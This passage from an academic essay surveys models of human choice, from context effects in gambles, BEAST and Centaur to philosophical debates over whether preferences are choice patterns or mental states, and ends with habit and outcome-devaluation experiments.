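where each j is a feature of the option, such as its price or quality. The person may have stable tastes uⱼ for each feature, but the weights wⱼ change with the options available, so no option has a stable overall utility.

A fixed utility function combined with softmax limits which combinations of choice rates a model can predict. Suppose 73% of people choose A over B and 73% choose B over C. With a softmax sharpness of 1, A is worth 1 more than B, and B is worth 1 more than C. A is therefore worth 2 more than C, so the model predicts that 88% will choose A over C. A context-dependent model, in which an option's value can change with the alternatives, allows any percentage for that third choice.

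Peterson and colleagues found that most of the context effect came from the payoffs of the competing gamble, while its probabilities mattered little. Their mixture model blends two utility functions, one with loss aversion and one that treats gains and losses alike. The blend depends on features of the pair of gambles, such as its largest and smallest payoffs. In this model, people are more loss-averse in some choices than in others, which no single function v can represent.

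Some of the context dependence may come more from how easily people can compare the gambles than from what they value. A coin toss that pays 11 or 12 euros always beats one that pays 9 or 10. A coin toss that pays 0 or 23 euros has the same average as the first, 11.50, but is much harder to compare with the one that pays 9 or 10. If people cared only about average winnings, softmax would predict the same split in both cases, but few people are likely to miss the better option in the easy case. Easy pairs like this were among those where prospect theory fell furthest short of the unconstrained network. For these pairs, the mixture model gives the worse gamble a fixed probability of being chosen, learnt from the data.

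Averaging over people could also produce context effects. A majority can have circular preferences even if each person has a consistent ranking. But Peterson and colleagues got similar results for individual participants in a second dataset of 1,000 problems, so averaging probably isn't the whole explanation.

It is less clear how much context matters outside experiments. Schwartzstein mentions a small literature by researchers who doubt that it does, and uses an example about choosing fruit from Shane Frederick and colleagues (2014), who had trouble reproducing a well-known context effect when they replaced numerical descriptions of products with pictures or real goods.

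### Predicting gambles without a utility function

Best Estimate and Sampling Tools (BEAST) is one of the most successful theories of risky choice. According to *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), it scores each gamble by adding its expected payoff, the average of a few outcomes the person imagines, and a random error. It has no utility curve or decision weights. It assumes that people imagine outcomes in one of four ways, by drawing them with the true probabilities, treating them all as equally likely, considering only whether they would win or lose, or expecting the worst.

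For example, suppose someone can have 3 euros for certain or a 0.8 chance of 4 euros. She scores each option by adding its expected value to the one outcome she imagines, and she makes no random error. The certain option scores 3 + 3 = 6. The gamble scores 3.2 + 4 = 7.2 if she imagines winning and 3.2 + 0 = 3.2 if she imagines losing. She takes the gamble 80% of the time if she imagines outcomes with their true probabilities, but only half the time if she treats winning and losing as equally likely. An unlikely outcome can therefore strongly influence her choice without any decision weights. She picks the option with the higher score, but she computes a new score for each choice, and the score doesn't represent a lasting utility for money.

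*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes an open competition to predict choices between gambles. The organisers released results from 210 problems for entrants to build their models and kept back 60 for the test. The full set included 14 classic anomalies, such as Allais's. The winning entry fed BEAST's predictions, along with features based on its components, into a machine-learning program. A version of BEAST without machine learning came second and wasn't significantly worse. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20.

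Plonsky and colleagues put these errors in context by estimating how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than each model did. The estimate is about 24 people for the winner, 23 for the runner-up and 15 for the entry without theory.

On 48 problems in which participants hadn't yet received feedback, BEAST's predictions of the share of people who would choose each gamble were typically off by 10 percentage points, compared with 14 for cumulative prospect theory with random error and about 37 for the same theory without it. Adding random error to prospect theory therefore improved predictions much more than switching from that version to BEAST.

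In Peterson and colleagues' larger dataset, BEAST on its own did worse than the unconstrained network. But Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report that a hybrid called BEAST-GB predicts more accurately than both neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural models, and that it carries over well to new experimental settings. A theory can therefore improve predictions even when it isn't the best predictor by itself.

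### The same gamble described differently

Outside the laboratory, people seldom see exact probabilities. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) used 1,000 pairs of gambles that a language model had described in words. In one pair, option A paid 1 for certain, while B paid 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise. B always pays more, so anyone who sees the numbers should choose it. But A was described as consistent and B as suited to risk-takers, so someone who read only the descriptions could sensibly choose A. Almost any choice can count as maximising expected utility here, because the the text leaves readers free to form very different expectations of what they would win.

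The most accurate model was a version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model, that Marantz and Plonsky had trained further on people's choices. Its mean squared error was 0.0110 when the training data also included numerical gambles, compared with 0.0395 for a model based on features that are important in BEAST. On numerical gambles, BEAST-GB was more accurate, with an error of about 0.009 compared with 0.0104 for GPT-4o. BEAST's advantage seems to depend on having numerical information, although Marantz and Plonsky acknowledge that they may have translated the theory into words badly.

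In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, Hong, Fan and Wang (2026) asked 2,640 participants to act as a supplier and decide which of two customers to target with a promotion. Participants saw the numbers but would have had to combine them to work out the expected sales and variance. Suppose one customer has a 0.2 chance of buying, the other has a 0.7 chance, and the promotion adds 0.1 to either. Expected sales are 1 either way, but the variance is 0.42 if the supplier targets the first customer and 0.32 if the supplier targets the second. Participants tended to choose the customer whose probability would rise more, and when the increases were equal, the one who was already more likely to buy. These choices favoured higher expected sales and lower variance, though participants were shown neither quantity.

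Hong and colleagues then used *symbolic regression*, in which a computer searches through possible formulas for one that is short and accurate. The best formulas relied mainly on each customer's probability of buying after the promotion and the size of the increase, and did not require calculating the exact expected payoff. Prospect theory also predicted these choices well, but Hong and colleagues find it implausible that participants worked out the full distribution of sales in their heads.

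Another group of participants saw the probabilities of zero, one and two sales for each option. They chose differently, but their expected payoff was no higher. Adding a prospect-theory term to the original formula captured the change. Both groups faced the same odds and payoffs, so a fixed utility function for money can't explain the difference without an account of how people read the problem.

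### Centaur

These models cover only choices under risk. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a model designed to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments on gambling, learning, memory, planning and other topics. Each record includes the instructions and everything one participant saw and did, written out as text. They trained Centaur to predict only the participants' responses.

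A tenth of the participants were kept back for testing. Models were scored by their average *negative log-likelihood*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to what the person actually did, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and a set of 14 established cognitive and statistical models, each used on the experiments it suited, scored 0.56. The geometric average of the probability given to the actual choice was 64% for Centaur and 57% for the established models. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment.

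Centaur also did well on experiments that weren't in its training data.

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Established model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Repeated choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

The established models were at some disadvantage in these comparisons. Binz and colleagues gave each of them one set of parameters for all participants, whereas researchers usually fit such models to each person separately. Centaur could adapt to each participant because its input included their earlier choices. In the task with three options, the established model also used parameters from a two-option task, and its score of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 from guessing.

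Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to look for a simpler model. In one experiment, participants chose between two products using positive or negative ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The original researchers had considered three strategies: adding up the ratings with fixed weights, counting all experts equally, and relying on the best expert who distinguishes the products. A blend of the last two fitted as well as Centaur. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple rules instead of using a weighted sum, but their blend is itself a weighted sum. With equal parts of each rule, the experts' weights are 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The result is therefore evidence against the particular weights in the original study, and a model in which people maximise a weighted sum of ratings can still fit the data.

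### The dispute over Centaur

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish predicting a person's next choice from producing a realistic series of choices. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for 50 rounds, and then the other does. A model that always repeats the person's previous choice will predict most rounds correctly, because people rarely switch. But when the model plays by itself, it repeats its own previous choice, so it will stay with the first machine even after the second starts paying out more often.

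When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play such a game, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. Plain Llama predicted people's choices less accurately but adapted in a more human way. In a second game, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur didn't. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do and predicted their choices less accurately than a specialised model did.

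Binz and colleagues had also run tests of this kind. In the exploration game, their simulated participants scored about as many points on average (54.1) as people did (52.8), and showed a similar tendency to explore uncertain options. But the two teams measured different things, and a model can match people's average score without changing its behaviour when the game gets longer. Namazova and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because their slot-machine data came from a simulated learner, not from people. Their results still give good reason to check Centaur on the task in question before using it in place of human participants.

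*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tests whether the model uses its instructions. Liu and Ding took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the established models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of responses, its predictions were still better on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat themselves.

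Centaur did better with the original text, so it makes some use of the context. A program that predicts people who never received the false order is also right to ignore it, although someone simulating a participant would want the program to obey. The result with responses alone is more troubling, and it also reflects badly on the established models, because a theory of how people learn from rewards should predict their choices better than a program that sees only which keys they pressed.

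Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that nobody has tested whether Centaur reproduces many of the effects that matter most to psychological theory. They add that it lacks basic human limits and so behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that a model of this kind could learn any data with statistical regularities, human or not. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur predicted human responses in economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial agent's with only 35%. This doesn't answer the objection, because they never trained Centaur on the agent's responses. Both critiques also deny that good prediction explains how people think. Binz and colleagues themselves describe turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step.

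### Noise, groups and individuals

Many of the differences between models are small compared with the randomness in the data. In Marantz and Plonsky's experiment, about 31 people faced each pair of gambles. If half the population would choose option A, the share who choose it in a sample of 31 has a variance of 0.25/31, or about 0.008. If 80% would choose it, the variance is about 0.005. The best model's mean squared error was 0.011, so roughly half to three quarters of it may come from the sampling of participants, which no model could predict. With only 100 test problems, the fall in error from 0.0121 to 0.0110 when GPT-4o was also trained on numerical gambles could easily be due to chance.

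Counting correctly predicted majorities has a similar limit. If 52% of the population prefers A, a sample of 31 will contain a majority for B about four times in ten, and a perfect model will look wrong. Peterson and colleagues' dataset is large enough to make small differences between theories more credible. However, their online participants chose clearly better gambles less reliably than people in laboratory studies did. Some of the patterns the networks learnt may be due to inattention, which wouldn't carry over to people who are concentrating.

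Srivastava and Sifar (2022), in *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, find it surprising that BEAST explains over 90% of the variation in choices between gambles, given how random such choices are. This is possible partly because group averages vary much less than individual choices. Suppose a thousand students face Ana's decision and the softmax model correctly predicts that 71% of them will study. The model describes the group almost perfectly, but anyone using it to guess what each student will do will be wrong 29% of the time.

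The best model for predicting a group's choices may also differ from the best one for individuals. Agassi and Plonsky point out that large comparisons have reached conflicting conclusions. Versions of BEAST won two prediction competitions, but a version of cumulative prospect theory came first when He, Analytis and Bhatia (2022) compared 58 models on how well they predicted individual choices. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted their mixture model to each participant, its mean squared error was 0.058, about 8% lower than the 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory.

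How much the predictions could improve depends on why the students' choices differ. If 710 of them always study and 290 never do, watching each student for one evening would make later predictions perfect. If each student studies on 71% of evenings at random, watching them wouldn't help. The overall percentage is the same in both cases, so a model can predict it exactly without distinguishing between them.

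## Are preferences patterns in choice or states of mind?

A model can predict choices well even if nobody has decided what a preference is. When an economist writes that Ana prefers studying to seeing her friend, this might mean only that she studies when she could do either. Or it might mean that she ranks studying higher in her mind, and that this ranking leads her to study. *Behaviourism* about preference is the view that preferences are patterns in people's choices, and *mentalism* is the view that they are states of mind that help to cause choices. Many economists favour behaviourism, while most philosophers of economics reject it.

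### Economics without minds

The behaviourist view goes back to a 1938 paper in which Samuelson set out to eliminate "the last vestiges of utility analysis" from economics. Economists had already replaced measured feelings with rankings, but nobody could observe a ranking either. Samuelson wanted to derive the laws of consumer demand from a consistency condition on purchases alone.

As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson could derive most of these laws from the condition, but not all. Suppose a shopper maximises utility, and we compensate her for any loss of buying power when prices change. A small rise in the price of bread must then change how much butter she buys by as much as an equal rise in the price of butter changes how much bread she buys. Samuelson couldn't derive this symmetry, and wrote that he didn't see why the problem was important.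 Hendrik Houthakker derived it in 1950 from a stronger condition on choices. Samuelson then declared that he had always wanted a theory with all the implications of utility theory but firmer foundations.

Revealed preference theory began as an attempt to get rid of utility, but Houthakker showed that it makes the same predictions about demand as utility theory. After Afriat's theorem, economists could also use it to construct utility functions from purchases and predict choices they hadn't observed.

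Psychologists and linguists largely abandoned behaviourism after Noam Chomsky criticised B. F. Skinner's account of language in 1959. For example, there are grammatical mistakes that children hardly ever make, although they would make them if they learnt by random trial and error. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, note that economists were slower to change. In 2005 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer circulated a paper called "The case for mindless economics", in reply to behavioural economists who wanted to put more psychology into economic models. Dietrich and List find three claims in it:

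- Only people's choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory.
- Two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent in every respect.
- An economic theory should represent people's choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, quotes Gul and Pesendorfer as writing that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous.

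### Stronger and weaker versions

An economist can accept the claim about evidence without accepting that preferences are nothing more than choices. The phrase "revealed preference" even suggests this combination, since what a choice reveals should be something other than the choice. The main positions are:

| View | What a preference is | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong behaviourism | A pattern in choices | Choices only |
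| Moderate behaviourism | A pattern in what someone does or would choose, given her beliefs | Choices, and possibly anything that helps to predict them |
| Mentalism with limited evidence | A state of mind | Choices only |
| Functionalism | Whatever inner state plays the role of a preference, such as motivating action | Choices, what people say, brain data |
| Substantive mentalism | An evaluation the person really forms, perhaps by conscious reasoning | Choices, what people say, brain data |

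*Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics* (Clarke, 2016) defends a moderate behaviourism. Suppose an economist's model includes the assumption that Eve likes lobster at least as much as steak. According to Clarke, the economist need only believe that in at least one situation Eve would choose lobster when steak was also on the menu, and the talk of preference is shorthand for this. Clarke compares the economist to a physicist who uses a model of a ball rolling down a frictionless slope but believes only that friction makes little difference.

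Clarke wants to protect economics from misguided psychological criticism. If a psychologist found that Eve orders lobster out of habit, the model could still be right about what she orders. But he rejects the rule that only choices count as evidence. An interview or a brain scan might help an economist work out what Eve would order from a menu she has never seen.

Hausman (2023) takes the mentalist side in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, describing preferences as rankings that take account of everything that influences a person's choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. He doesn't require the rankings to be well informed or carefully thought out, and accepts that some rest on a whim.

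### The objection from belief

Hausman and others have long objected that people choose on the basis of beliefs as well as preferences. Their argument has four steps:

1. If preferences were patterns in choices, anyone who knew all of a person's choices would know her preferences.
2. What she chooses depends both on what she prefers and on what she believes about her options.
3. Different combinations of preference and belief can therefore produce the same choices.
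4. So her choices alone don't fix her preferences, and preferences can't simply be patterns in choices.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would probably be wrong about what Sam will do next time.

Reward-maximising models also represent beliefs and preferences separately. The patient Ana values passing the exam at 8 however likely she thinks she is to pass, but she won't study if she doubts it enough. That value therefore can't be a pattern in her choices. At most, her rewards, discount factor and beliefs together describe such a pattern.

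A behaviourist can reply that beliefs are part of the circumstances in which people choose. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts a "limited mentalism", in which economists need mental states only to say what the options are. Their description of an option must fit the person's beliefs about it and include any feature the person perceives that would affect their choice. Sam's option was to eat what looked like avocado cream. To say that Sam prefers this to eating nothing means only that Sam does or would choose it. The colour of the tub doesn't belong in the description unless a different colour would change Sam's choice.

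Beck objects that this reintroduces preferences under another name. A feature presumably affects Sam's choice because Sam cares about it, so an economist who lists such features is listing what motivates Sam. The objection only partly succeeds, because an experimenter could change the label on the tub, then its colour, and record what Sam does each time without any theory of why. But the experimenter would have to know whether Sam believed the new label. Hausman argues that we can find out what people believe only by assuming something about what they want, though he grants that Thoma could leave this task to others.

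Hausman also points out an awkward consequence of Thoma's account, using an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio and wrongly thinks it is closed. On Thoma's account, the two men make different choices because Tony believes he has no alternative, so an observer can't tell what either man chose by watching where he went.

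The objection from belief defeats strong behaviourism, which can't account for Tony's mistake. Thoma's version survives, but she has to give up the idea that economists can observe choices without knowing anything about minds. She can accept this because she has a different reason for being a behaviourist. People choose by habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long thought, and researchers have applied the same theory to rats and pigeons. If preferences are patterns in choice, economists can use the theory without settling which of these processes produces a choice. Moscati agrees that this is a benefit but notes that ignoring psychology also has drawbacks, which Thoma doesn't weigh against it.

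### Sen's apples

In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who takes larger apples over smaller ones at home. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple at a party, the guest politely takes the medium one. If the large apple has already gone, the guest takes the small one. The guest isn't being irrational, but no ranking of the three apples fits both choices, because the guest picks medium over small in the first case and small over medium in the second.

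The choices become consistent if we treat the largest apple on the plate as a different option from the same apple next to a larger one. The guest then ranks a medium apple that isn't the largest first, a small apple second, and a medium apple that is the largest third. Thoma's rule for describing options allows this distinction, since whether an apple is the largest affects what the guest takes. Moderate behaviourists can therefore accommodate the example, although a modeller who knew nothing about table manners might not think of the right description.

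Even with the right description, the guest's choices don't show why he avoids the largest apple. He may want to leave it for someone else, hope to make a good impression, or follow a rule of etiquette without weighing anything up. Dietrich and List argue that one of these explanations can be correct even if all of them fit his choices so far. The guest would describe his reasons differently in each case, and might act differently in new situations. For example, a guest who cared only about making a good impression might take the largest apple when nobody was looking.

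Sen had raised a further difficulty in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". He distinguished *sympathy*, where someone else's suffering makes you feel worse, from *commitment*, where you act to stop it because you think it is wrong, even if it doesn't make you feel worse. In one of his examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which one the first would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," says the first boy, and the second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got. The complaint makes sense if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of fairness while wanting the large one. His choice would not reveal which apple he would have been happier to get.

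On Hausman's definition, the first boy's sense of fairness helps form his preferences instead of competing with them. He prefers taking the small apple to taking the large one, but may also prefer being left with the large one to being left with the small one. This removes the conflict between preference and choice. However, the ranking no longer distinguishes what the boy wants from what he thinks he owes to others, which matters if someone uses it to measure his welfare.

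### Outcomes that nobody can choose

The first boy can't choose which apple the other boy leaves him, yet he has a preference about it. Hausman argues that game theory depends on preferences of this kind. Suppose Ana can stay at home or meet her friend, who will then pick either a film or a noisy bar. She prefers the film to staying at home, and staying at home to the bar, so whether she goes depends on which she expects him to pick. A game theorist has to give her a utility for the film and another for the bar, although she never chooses between them. Similarly, voters care who wins an election, but no single voter chooses the winner.

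Gul and Pesendorfer need such preferences too. Moscati reports that critics found them in the two economists' 2001 model of temptation. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues more generally that standard economics has content that no procedure for observing choices could reveal.

Clarke and Thoma define preferences partly by hypothetical choices, which solves some of these cases. We can say that Ana prefers the film because she would pick it if the decision were hers. The solution works less well for the boy with the apples, because an apple he picked himself would not be one the other boy had left him.

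Hausman also objects that a hypothetical choice is only a prediction. When we say that Ana would pick the film, we attribute to her a current disposition to pick it if she believed she could. Hausman counts this disposition as a mental preference because it depends on a belief. Guala calls preferences dispositions but does not call all of them mental, since committees and robots can have them too. Hausman accepts this and restricts his own view to human beings.

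Clarke's definition is also limited because it relies on the ordinary idea of preference. Ana might choose the bar if her tastes changed, so he counts only situations in which her ordinary preferences are the same as they are now. He acknowledges that the definition therefore can't replace the ordinary idea. He explains what an economist has to believe to use a model, but not what about Ana makes the model work.

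### The comparison with electrons

Dietrich and List argue that economists should treat preferences as physicists treat electrons, which are real although nobody can observe them directly. Their argument is:

1. Our best theories of economic decision-making include something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In any normal science, researchers provisionally accept that the things their best theories require are real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
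3. Economics is a normal science.
4. Economists should therefore provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

Dietrich and List also argue that a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. The evidence can also grow, as it did when physicists detected the Higgs boson, which had until then been only theoretical. As functionalists, Dietrich and List hold that a state can count as a preference because of what it does, whatever it is made of. They therefore don't conclude that economists should study neurons instead of preferences.

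The first premise is open to doubt. Moscati points out that some serious theories of decision-making contain only simple rules and no preferences. BEAST adds to the doubt, because it predicts choices between gambles well while scoring the options afresh each time. Dietrich and List could count those scores as momentary preferences, but a score that exists only during one choice is far from the stable ranking in economics textbooks. Their argument gives economists good reason to believe in whatever inner states the best theory posits, but it doesn't guarantee that these will include stable preferences.

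Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, doubts that, before choosing, people usually form attitudes towards options as detailed as a consistent ranking needs. Suppose Ana drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an exam and coffee makes her nervous. In everyday life, we explain this by saying that she likes coffee and wants to stay calm. A consistent ranking needs much more detailed options, such as coffee on a morning with no exam and enough milk left for her flatmate. Thoma thinks it simpler to treat the ranking as a summary of choices, which may then help us work out the everyday likings behind them.

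Beck replies that a functionalist can identify Ana's preference with the whole mechanism that leads her to coffee on ordinary mornings and tea on exam mornings, even if she isn't aware of all of it. An economist who had seen her only on ordinary mornings might give her a utility function that always puts coffee first. This function would summarise the observed choices accurately but misdescribe the mechanism. Beck's reply answers Thoma's doubt about whether people form such detailed attitudes. It doesn't show that functionalism is more informative than Thoma's view, because her view also covers hypothetical choices, and the function is wrong about what Ana would drink before an exam.

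Functionalism and moderate behaviourism may in fact be hard to tell apart. Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, considers a model in which Eve has a utility of 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for a Beyoncé song, and thinks there is a 25% chance that the top card in a deck is a diamond. She can have one of two gambles:

| Gamble | If the card is a diamond | Otherwise | Expected utility |
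|---|---|---|---|
| I | Beyoncé | Aerosmith | 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95 |
| II | Aerosmith | Beyoncé | 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 80 = 85 |

Eve therefore takes gamble I. A functionalist adds that, for each number, something in Eve plays its role, so that changing that thing would change her choices as the formula predicts. For instance, if her estimate of the chance of a diamond rose to 75%, she would switch to gamble II.

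Clarke presents functionalists with a dilemma about what this "something" can be. If it can be anything, even a mere tendency to choose in certain ways, functionalists are saying little that a behaviourist would deny. If it has to be a more substantial inner state, the model depends on risky claims about Eve's brain. The most defensible functionalism probably makes some commitment to inner causes but not to any particular anatomy, which makes it more informative than a list of hypothetical choices but also easier to refute.

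### Can a pattern cause a choice?

Economists often say people chose something because they preferred it. If the preference just is the choice, this means they chose it because they chose it. Vredenburgh (2019) answers in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that a preference can explain a single choice by showing how that choice fits into a wider pattern. The economist Ian Little had made a similar point in 1949. He thought a map of England explains the terrain, even though people make the map using only the terrain.

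Some defenders go further and suggest that one choice can cause another. Beck tests this with an account of causation on which X causes Y if changing X would change Y when everything else that independently affects Y stays the same. Suppose Ana chooses coffee over tea and, when offered a coin toss for coffee or a coin toss for tea, chooses the one for coffee. If her preference for coffee is only the first choice, we could change it by jogging her arm so that she picks up the tea. But this wouldn't change whatever made her want coffee, so she would still choose the coin toss for coffee. To change both choices, we would have to change something in her that produces them.

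Beck's argument is convincing against the idea that the first choice causes the second. It doesn't refute Vredenburgh's idea that preferences explain choices by describing a pattern, since such a pattern needn't cause the choices in it. Behaviourists can keep this kind of explanation, but they can't also say that preferences cause people's choices.

A behaviourist might instead say that the context, including the person's expectations, causes the choice. Beck discusses another of Guala's examples, in which neither Tony nor Vincent gives money towards a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that there will be no fair, while Vincent hates fairs and would never give. For a mentalist, Tony's regret is clearly relevant, because it suggests that he wants the fair and would contribute if others did. Beck argues that behaviourists can't easily explain why a feeling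 should be evidence of this. Clarke can at least use the regret, since he accepts any evidence about what people would choose, but Gul and Pesendorfer's rule excludes it. An organiser who followed their rule and had only past donations as evidence would treat the two men alike, and might never think of telling Tony that his neighbours had started to give.

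## When does a model that fits choices also explain them?

Even if preferences are states of mind, as mentalists hold, economists might not need to describe them correctly. Milton Friedman gave the classic argument for this in 1953, with the example of an expert billiard player. We could predict his shots very well by assuming that he knows the laws of mechanics, judges every angle exactly and solves the equations in an instant. He does none of this, and might say that he "just figures it out". Friedman still thought the assumption was good, because a player whose shots didn't roughly match those calculations wouldn't be an expert. He argued that economists can likewise treat firms as if they calculated how to maximise their expected returns, since firms that fall far short tend to go out of business.

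This argument works less well for Ana than for firms, because she faces nothing like bankruptcy if she sees her friend too often. Friedman also accepted that a theory must state where it applies. The formula for objects falling in a vacuum works for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather.

A more serious problem is that two models can fit every shot so far but predict different next shots. Suppose the club fits a slower cloth to the table and tells the player exactly how much slower it is. If he solves equations, he will put in the new number and play as well as before, but if he relies on a feel for the old table, he will leave his first few shots short. Both accounts fit his past shots equally well. Friedman could say that the equation-solving model fails on the new cloth, but someone who has to forecast before the change needs a reason to trust one model over the other, and one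 good reason is that the model describes how the player produces his shots.

Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, describe a similar failure in neural networks trained on simulated orbits. The networks predicted the orbits accurately but did badly on related physics problems, which suggests they hadn't learnt the law that generated the orbits. Serre and Pavlick have the same worry about Centaur, the model trained on millions of human choices.

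### What, how and in what tissue

Whether a reward model explains a choice also depends on what we want explained. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe anything that processes information.

| Level | Question | A cash register | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it compute, and why? | The sum of the prices, because that is what the customer owes | The option with the highest discounted sum of rewards |
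| Algorithmic | By what procedure? | Adding digits from right to left and carrying | Planning ahead, looking up stored values, or following a rule |
| Implementational | In what material? | Gears or a microchip | Neurons |

A reward function and a discount factor belong to the computational level, so they imply which option Ana will choose but not how she arrives at it. Temporal-difference learning is a proposal about the procedure, and the finding that dopamine neurons carry prediction errors is about the physical implementation. A modeller can therefore be right about what Ana computes and wrong about how. For example, her choices may have the highest total reward even if her brain compares options feature by feature and never works out an overall value.

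A computational description does more than restate behaviour if changing the worth of an outcome changes the choice in the way the formula implies. The rule that created the triviality problem, which gives Ana a reward of 1 for whatever she does and −1 for anything else, fails this requirement because nobody can change those rewards without first changing her behaviour.

### Forecasting a change

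Suppose one model contains only the fact that Ana studies on 71% of evenings before an exam, while another uses the usual rewards, a γ of 0.9 and softmax choice with a sharpness of 1. Both predict the same behaviour until the university announces that exam results will arrive one period later. The first model's prediction stays at 71%. In the second, the value of studying falls from 6.2 to −1 + 0.81 × 8 = 5.48, so the probability that she studies falls to 54%.

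Economists call models that infer preferences *structural*, and models that only summarise behaviour *reduced-form*. As Rawat and Rust explain, a reduced-form model can forecast the effect of a tax if the tax has varied enough in the past. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so there is hardly any record of how Danes behave when it is lower. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore inferred Danes' preferences from their decisions about owning and trading cars under the existing tax, then calculated what would happen at other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

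Rawat and Rust compare such calculations to crash tests, but a crash test uses a real car. Gillingham and colleagues calculated the effects of a reform without comparing them with the results of an actual one. Their study shows why economists want to know people's preferences, not just their buying habits, but it isn't evidence that the inferred preferences are correct.

Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in the 1970s, Daniel McFadden and colleagues studied how commuters traded off time and money when choosing between cars and buses. They predicted that 6.3% of commuters would use the new trains. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual figure was 6.2%. McFadden later said they had been lucky to come so close, given the margin of error. Still, the result is good evidence that travel time and cost influenced commuters roughly as they did in the model, because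 there were no BART journeys yet to fit the model to. It doesn't show that commuters added up minutes and dollars in their heads.

### Making the outcome worthless

Suppose Ana has met her friend at the same café every Thursday for a year. She may go because she expects to enjoy his company, or only because it is Thursday. If they quarrel on Wednesday and she no longer wants to see him, the first explanation implies that she will stay at home, and the second that she may still go.

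Psychologists call this kind of test *outcome devaluation*. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard version with rats. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then let them eat pellets until they are full, or make them feel sick after eating some. When the rats return to the lever, it no longer delivers anything, so they can't learn from tasting the pellets again that pressing is no longer worthwhile. After moderate training, the rats press less than they would for food they still want, but after extensive training they keep pressing.

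The moderately trained rats behave as if they press to get the food. We can't explain the overtrained rats' pressing this way, though past rewards still explain how they acquired the habit. A temporal-difference learner would also keep pressing until it experienced the worse outcome. A reward model can therefore explain why a rat learnt to press without explaining why it is pressing now.

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported a similar effect in people. Participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days did not. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through longer training, with outcomes that included electric shocks, loud noises and snacks, and failed each time. Two of these were attempts to repeat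 Tricomi's experiment.

Two later teams also found no effect of longer training. Most of their participants kept pressing even after one day of training, and the teams suggested that a single day had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They used money instead, and devalued one outcome by making it a loss. Of their 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted their behaviour, including 40 of the 52 who had trained for three days and 31 of the 55 who had trained for one. If longer training had strengthened habits, a smaller share of the three-day group should have adjusted. Students who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant, so some had probably misunderstood the instructions. *The degraded contingency test fails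 to detect habit induction in humans* reports that another standard test, which weakens the link between an action and its outcome, also showed no effect of longer training.

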